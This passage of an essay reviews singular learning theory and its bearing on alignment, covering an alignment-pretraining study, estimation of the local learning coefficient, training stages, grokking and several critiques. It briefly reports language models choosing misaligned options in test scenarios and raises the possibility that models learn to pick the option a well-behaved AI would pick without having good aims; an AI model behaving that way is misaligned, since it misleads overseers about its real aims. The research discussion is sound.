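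Hoogland's more detailed account of the story weakens the reply. After a boiler explosion killed ten people at Norwich in 1817, a parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests. None of these required thermodynamics, which came decades later. The paper's other example, nuclear power, is better, since nobody could have built a safe reactor by trial and error. The dispute is over whether advanced AI is more like a boiler or a reactor.

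A recent experiment gives the objection some support. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied what the training text said about AI. They then gave the models thousands of questions, each describing a short scenario with an aligned and a misaligned option. The baseline model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. When about 1% of the training text consisted of synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, the rate fell to 9%. On questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents, it fell from 40% to 6%. Filtering out most text about AI was less effective, lowering the rate on the main questions to 31%. The benefit of the extra documents persisted after all the models went through the same fine-tuning. When told to be helpful, honest and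 harmless, the baseline chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the extra documents.

This strongly supports the premise that data shape alignment. It also shows that trial and error can work, because Tice and colleagues chose the data without using singular learning theory. Still, they report effects they cannot explain. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of training worked almost as well as adding ten times as many throughout. Models trained on extra stories about misaligned AI were less misaligned than the baseline after fine-tuning. A theory of how data shape structure ought to explain such results, but so far singular learning theory has not.

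The paper's point about testing also applies to these scores. Two-option questions can't show whether a model chooses the good option because it has acquired good aims or because it has learned which option the well-behaved AI picks in this kind of story. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are simple, and the cost of training kept them from repeating the training with different random seeds.

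### Could understanding be out of reach?

The opposite objection is that theory would help but is too hard, so effort should go into policy and into safeguards around deployed systems. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that interpretability has already done better than sceptics expected. Researchers have found a great deal of structure in large language models using sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into parts that people can often recognise. The authors concede, however, that the level of understanding needed for safety may be unattainable.

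Newer work bears on whether the geometry of the loss can provide that understanding. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied a billion-parameter language model in which they had already identified a bracket-matching circuit by intervening on its parts. They followed 144 components through 154 stages of training. As the loss became more sharply curved around a component, the component's causal effect on the task tended to grow, with a median correlation of 0.51. But most of this correlation reflected a trend across the whole model, so it is little help in identifying which components perform the task. A measure closer to λ was more specific to each component, but it did not track a circuit component's growth after that component had formed.

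Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also quote the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who wrote in 1926 that the inside of a star seems less accessible than any other place in the universe. Physicists came to understand the interior of stars by testing their theories against the light that reaches us. But a star is a ball of gas that a few laws describe throughout. A trained network may be more like the tiger in Pepin Lehalleur's forum comment, which has many specialised parts.

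## Does the theory describe networks as they are actually trained?

Watanabe's posterior is defined over the whole parameter space, so it can give a region high probability however hard that region is to reach by training. Stochastic gradient descent follows a single path in small steps and can only end where those steps lead. Nobody has proved that it tends to end in the regions to which the posterior gives high probability. The warning that learning may settle on a simpler, misaligned solution therefore applies to real networks only if the local geometry of the loss also guides the path of gradient descent.

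### Two craters

The LessWrong user kh made this point in 2024, in *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory*. A loss landscape over two parameters could have two craters of identical shape, one with a valley running down into it and the other isolated in a plain. λ is the same at the bottom of both, because it depends only on the immediate surroundings. But training reaches the crater with the valley from far more starting points, because getting one parameter right already lowers the loss there, and getting the second right lowers it further. To reach the isolated crater, training has to get both right at once. kh expects this disadvantage to grow exponentially with the number of parameters that must be right at once, and compares the structures that do form to the eye, which evolved through steps that were each useful.

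Pepin Lehalleur's Discord remarks, relayed in a comment under kh's post, were a reply to this argument. He agrees with much of it, including that networks build their circuits step by step and that this rules out a "naive SGD = Bayes" equation. He doubts that anyone has defended that equation beyond toy models, at least not for a long time. He differs from kh mainly in being more optimistic that researchers can identify the geometric quantities that control circuit growth. He expects these quantities to come from the singularities of the loss, and perhaps also from those of the "effective losses" of individual circuits. The local learning coefficient would be the most important of them.

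He is also unsatisfied with a purely empirical approach. A few simple observations of an ordinary physical system usually reveal the variables that matter, such as temperature and pressure, but a network has so many dimensions that we can observe it only through mathematical tools. The loss is clearly one "thermodynamic variable", he argues, but if it were the only one, learning would be much more chaotic and unpredictable than it is. On one view, developmental interpretability is "just" the search for the missing variables.

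This is a research hope, and it means no longer applying Watanabe's global theorem directly to real networks. The craters also remain a problem. Their floors look alike, so a local measure can help only if researchers take it while the network is still descending.

### Estimating λ in a trained network

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, worked out how to take such a measurement. They start from a trained setting w\* and let the parameters wander around it. Each step moves a little downhill on a random batch of data, adds a pull back towards w\*, and adds random noise. In the ideal case, the walk visits a setting w in proportion to

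exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖²)

where Lₙ is the loss on the n training examples, γ is the strength of the pull, and β is an inverse temperature, which they set to 1/log n. They average the loss over the settings visited and compute

λ̂(w\*) = nβ (average loss − loss at w\*)

The volume formula explains why this works. The amount of parameter space with excess loss below ε grows like ε^λ, and the walk visits a setting with excess loss ε in proportion to exp(−nβε). The average excess loss is therefore about λ/(nβ), and multiplying it by nβ gives λ. In the two-number model with 10,000 observations, nβ is about 1,086, so λ = 1/2 gives an average excess loss of about 0.00046. A regular model with two parameters would have twice that. The higher temperature spreads the walk out a little further, because at β = 1 it would stay so close to the optimum that the random fluctuations of a finite dataset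 would be as large as the effect.

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, and its estimates closely matched Aoyagi's values. But Hitchcock and Hoogland point out in *From Global to Local* that this test compared estimates at randomly generated settings with the smallest λ in the whole model, which is only a lower bound for the λ at each setting. Their own test used settings whose λ they knew exactly. They included both the most degenerate settings and more typical ones because of Pepin Lehalleur's comments on an earlier draft.

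They compared five sampling methods. All five seemed able to give the right value on average at some step size, but the standard method did so only at step sizes where a significant fraction of its runs diverged. A variant that adapts the step to each parameter was accurate over a wider range. The standard method still gave values that were too low at the most degenerate settings, and the adaptive one gave values that were too high at typical settings. In a small language model, where nobody knows the true λ, they found that the standard method, which earlier studies relied on, can return plausible but wrong values without any obvious warning.

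No one has proved that any of these samplers should work. The usual convergence theorems assume that the slope of the loss does not grow too fast, and Hitchcock and Hoogland show that linear networks with more than one layer violate this assumption. They call the success of local sampling an open theoretical problem.

A second gap is that the theory defines λ only at minima, but researchers also apply the estimator elsewhere. A network in the middle of training is not at a minimum, and kh notes that large language models do not reach one even at the end. In his slides, Pepin Lehalleur calls it a "mystery" that λ̂ still behaves well when the network is not at the optimal settings and seems to measure complexity consistently everywhere. He asks what it measures geometrically away from the optimum. Part of the good behaviour may come from the pull, whose strength is γ. In a direction where the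 loss has curvature h, the contribution to λ̂ is ½ · nβh/(nβh + γ), so a strong pull hides every direction in which the loss curves only weakly, and the estimate can be stable without being correct.

Comparisons between similar networks can still be informative. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum. Most runs reached a training loss of about zero, so they could not be distinguished by training loss. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with lower λ̂ and higher accuracy on test images.

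### Stages of training

If Pepin Lehalleur is right about local geometry, changes in λ̂ should coincide with changes inside the network. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for this in a language model with 3 million parameters. They estimated λ at many points in training, smoothed the curve, and marked a boundary wherever it levelled off. Then they examined what the model had learned between the boundaries:

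| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which word tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | It began to use the position of words and learned common phrases |
| 6,500–8,500 | Components that look back at the previous word developed |
| 8,500–17,000 | The induction circuit formed, and the model began to learn from its input |
| After 17,000 | They found no significant change |

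Repeating the training with other random seeds produced similar boundaries. The match is encouraging, since the λ̂ curve contains no information about circuits. But a network changes in many ways during training, so a sceptic would want to know how often randomly placed boundaries would line up with some change equally well.

Hoogland and colleagues trained a second model, with 50,000 parameters, to infer a linear rule from examples in its input and predict the next output. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, λ̂ fell steeply and the model's predictions kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. So the network became simpler by this measure and generalised less well outside its training distribution. This is consistent with Watanabe's λ/n result, which concerns new data from the same distribution, but alignment depends on how networks generalise to other distributions.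 The fall in λ̂ is also a puzzle for the theory, because in the standard transition in internal model selection the loss falls and λ rises. Hoogland and colleagues say that fully explaining the stages in which λ̂ falls is an open problem. They suspect that λ̂ fell partly because many weights in the network's normalisation layers collapsed to zero, which left the output insensitive to other parameters.

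Hoogland and colleagues do not claim to have shown that degeneracy causes the changes. In the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, they call the evidence "suggestive", and the title has "and" where the other version's title has "drives".

Carroll and colleagues (2025) observed something closer to the textbook transition. They trained transformers on the same kind of regression problem, but with a limited set of rules. When the number of rules was intermediate, the networks first approached a general solution that works for any rule, then moved to a more complex one specialised to the rules in the training data. Internal model selection predicts this order as the number of observations grows, whereas here it appeared as the number of training steps grew.

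In grokking, the order is reversed. A network first memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, starts to do well on new ones. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to add numbers modulo 53, and repeated the run with 100 random seeds. Training accuracy reached its maximum almost at once. λ̂ rose and then fell, and as it fell, accuracy on unseen sums climbed sharply. Since they computed λ̂ from the training data alone, it carried information about generalisation that the training accuracy did not.

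Cullen and colleagues interpret this as a move from a memorising solution with a high λ to a generalising one with a low λ. Their evidence for that order is the measured curve, because the formulas they derive for λ do not establish it. For this network, the memorising formula gives at most 27,136 and the formula for the later solution gives 80,896, but the two values are not directly comparable. The first treats the hidden layer as frozen, and the second is a reference value that drops if the trained network effectively uses fewer units. Cullen and colleagues also say that they have not analysed the dynamics of gradient descent, and that λ ranks the solutions without determining when training moves between them.

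kh offers a rival explanation for that move. kh holds that grokking happens almost only when training penalises large weights, because the generalising structure forms slowly but eventually gets more output from the same total weight. kh adds that nothing interesting happens when a network drifts at random among settings of equal loss. The runs that Cullen and colleagues plot included a small penalty of this kind, so the move could reflect a preference for degeneracy or a preference for small weights.

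### Is a low λ the right kind of simplicity?

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, thinks gradient descent and Bayesian learning behave quite similarly in practice, so the gap between them doesn't trouble him. He objects instead that the theory doesn't link a low λ to the kind of simplicity that makes a guess plausible, and therefore doesn't explain why neural networks generalise from limited data.

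Skalse's example is a model with 15 parameters that computes polynomials. The constant term is one parameter, the coefficient of x is a product of two, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. The constant 1 and the function x⁴ both fit a single observation of 1 at x = 1. Skalse argues that λ favours the more complicated function, because more parameters can vary without changing it. His general point is correct, but this example doesn't quite work. λ is 5/2 whichever of the two functions is the truth, and the multiplicity is 11 for the constant and 7 for x⁴, which slightly favours the constant. An even smaller model is enough to prove his point. Let a single parameter t give the function (1 − t³)x⁴. At t = 0 the model computes x⁴ and λ is 1/6. At t = 1 it computes zero, surely the simpler function, and λ is 1/2.

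Murfet replied that λ measures how hard it is to specify a function with a given model's parameters, and was never meant to measure the simplicity of the function itself. He thought the theory came close to explaining how a model with a huge number of parameters can generalise at all, but did not yet explain why neural networks in particular generalise on natural data. Skalse agreed that this was exactly his criticism.

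Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, was less conciliatory in a comment that someone posted for him. Skalse had written that the theory abstracts away from the map between parameters and functions. Forré objects that λ depends on this map, along with the data distribution and the prior, and that Watanabe's λ/n is a real result about generalisation. In his view, deep learning researchers are interested in a different question from the one the theory currently answers. Forré is right about what λ depends on, but the theorem holds for every map, including unhelpful ones like the cubic above. Showing that neural networks have a helpful map therefore takes further evidence, although Skalse himself expects that they do.

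The alignment argument also depends on that evidence. There are reasons to expect misaligned solutions to be simpler in the everyday sense, but internal model selection favours solutions with a low λ. Everyday simplicity and low λ may well be correlated in neural networks, but Watanabe's theorems don't guarantee it.

### Do singularities explain the measurements?

Dmitry Vaintrob concedes more to the theory than the other critics do. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* (2025), he accepts for the sake of argument that training is Bayesian, and he agrees that Watanabe's formulas are exact once there are enough data, but he doubts that real networks ever have enough.

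One reason is that exact singularities are fragile. In the deep linear network with ten 10×10 matrices, changing the zero target even slightly so that it becomes invertible raises λ from 27.5 to 50. A real network only approximates its ideal solution, so Vaintrob expects most of the interesting degeneracy to disappear in the strict limit, apart from a modest amount due to symmetries of the architecture. His other reason is that, in the worst case, the amount of data needed before the formulas become accurate grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters. Cullen and colleagues trained a network with 162,816 parameters, and there are only 2,809 sums to learn from.

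Pepin Lehalleur had given a partial answer in his lectures the year before. The singularity need not be exact if the singular theory also works at moderate n for models that are only nearly singular, as it does for the function a² + b⁴ + 0.0001b². Vaintrob concedes that his two general reasons are not strong on their own, since worst cases often don't occur. He relies mainly on two examples in which he thinks the nearby singular model also fails.

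The first is modular addition, the same task that Cullen and colleagues studied. Vaintrob cites a theory in which each hidden unit draws its weights at random from a common distribution, and reports that experiments confirm its predictions. In this theory, the leading term of the free energy comes from the number of units, not from the region around any singularity. Its coefficient is an integral that need not be a rational number, whereas λ always is. Cullen and colleagues found that the final λ̂ grows in proportion to the number of hidden units and took this as support for their formula. But the same growth would also follow from Vaintrob's account, because each unit contributes a fixed number of degrees of freedom.

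The second example is the approximation of a large weight matrix by a product of two thinner ones, which is a two-layer linear network. The analysis depends on the large matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches space in different directions. In trained networks, most of them shrink gradually, roughly as i^(−α) for the i-th value, with α between 0.3 and 0.5. To apply the singular theory, one has to choose a cut-off and treat everything below it as zero. Vaintrob reports that no cut-off gives even the right rate of growth for the free energy. He leaves out most of the mathematics, so this is harder to check than the first example, but a simplified case shows why it is plausible. Suppose the loss has curvature 1/i in the i-th of 1,000 directions. With n observations, one can detect roughly the first n directions, so the count is about ten at n = 10 and a hundred at n = 100.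 It keeps rising until it includes all the directions, without first levelling off at a value that could serve as λ.

Pepin Lehalleur's remark and Vaintrob's objection are therefore compatible. The singular theory works at moderate n when a wide gap separates the large effects from the negligible ones, as in the function with the 0.0001, and it fails when effects of every size are present. We can't tell from the successful tests on deep linear networks which case is typical, because Hitchcock and Hoogland built their settings around exact singularities. Murfet had told Skalse that it is an empirical question whether the formulas hold at realistic sizes, and that they had worked surprisingly well on small models.

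Vaintrob admires many of the experiments but wants to describe them differently. In his terms, λ̂ is a heat capacity, a measure of how the average loss responds to temperature, and it is meaningful whether or not a singularity lies nearby. If he is right, the susceptibilities behind patterning would also remain useful. Pepin Lehalleur is similarly searching for missing thermodynamic variables, but he expects singularity theory to supply them. Vaintrob's view is a bigger problem for the calculation of when a simpler solution gives way to a more accurate one, because that calculation treats the λ of each solution as a constant. If the effective complexity keeps changing with the amount of data, the predicted switching point can be badly wrong.
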